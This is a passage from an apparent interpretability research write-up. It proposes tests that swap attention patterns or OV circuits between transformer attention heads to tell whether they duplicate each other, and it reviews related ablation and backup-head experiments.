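If copying one head's attention pattern or OV circuit into the other doesn't change the model's behaviour in either case, the heads are probably duplicates. If only the copied pattern does harm, the heads write interchangeable content but attend to different tokens or act under different conditions. If only the copied OV circuit does harm, they attend to the same tokens but write different content. An OV circuit's overall strength should be adjusted before copying, since two heads may write the same content at different strengths.

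If removing a head leaves the output unchanged, other heads may also be compensating for it. If the component that reads the feature caps its value, the head could even stop contributing without affecting the output. One should therefore repeat the test with likely substitutes also removed, and compare the feature's value as well as the final prediction.

Existing experiments come close to these tests in several ways:

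- Singh and colleagues kept the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors from an intact run while removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first layer mattered through its effect on the second.
- *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes replacing the patterns of four, six or all eight heads in a layer with uniform attention, which keeps the OV circuits but removes any preference between tokens.
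- *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) did this in a model of gene activity. Changing five or ten selected heads had no effect on its predictions.
- Rushing and Nanda gave backup name movers the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names.

The last experiment comes closest to an exchange between heads. It shows that the two kinds of head respond similarly to the same input, but it changes the attention and the content together. None of these experiments replaces one head's attention pattern or OV circuit with another's, so on this evidence the copying tests are only proposals.

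The three heads behind the "Which" feature in GELU-2L would be a good first case. They are in the last attention layer of a two-layer model, so no later heads could compensate for removing any of them.
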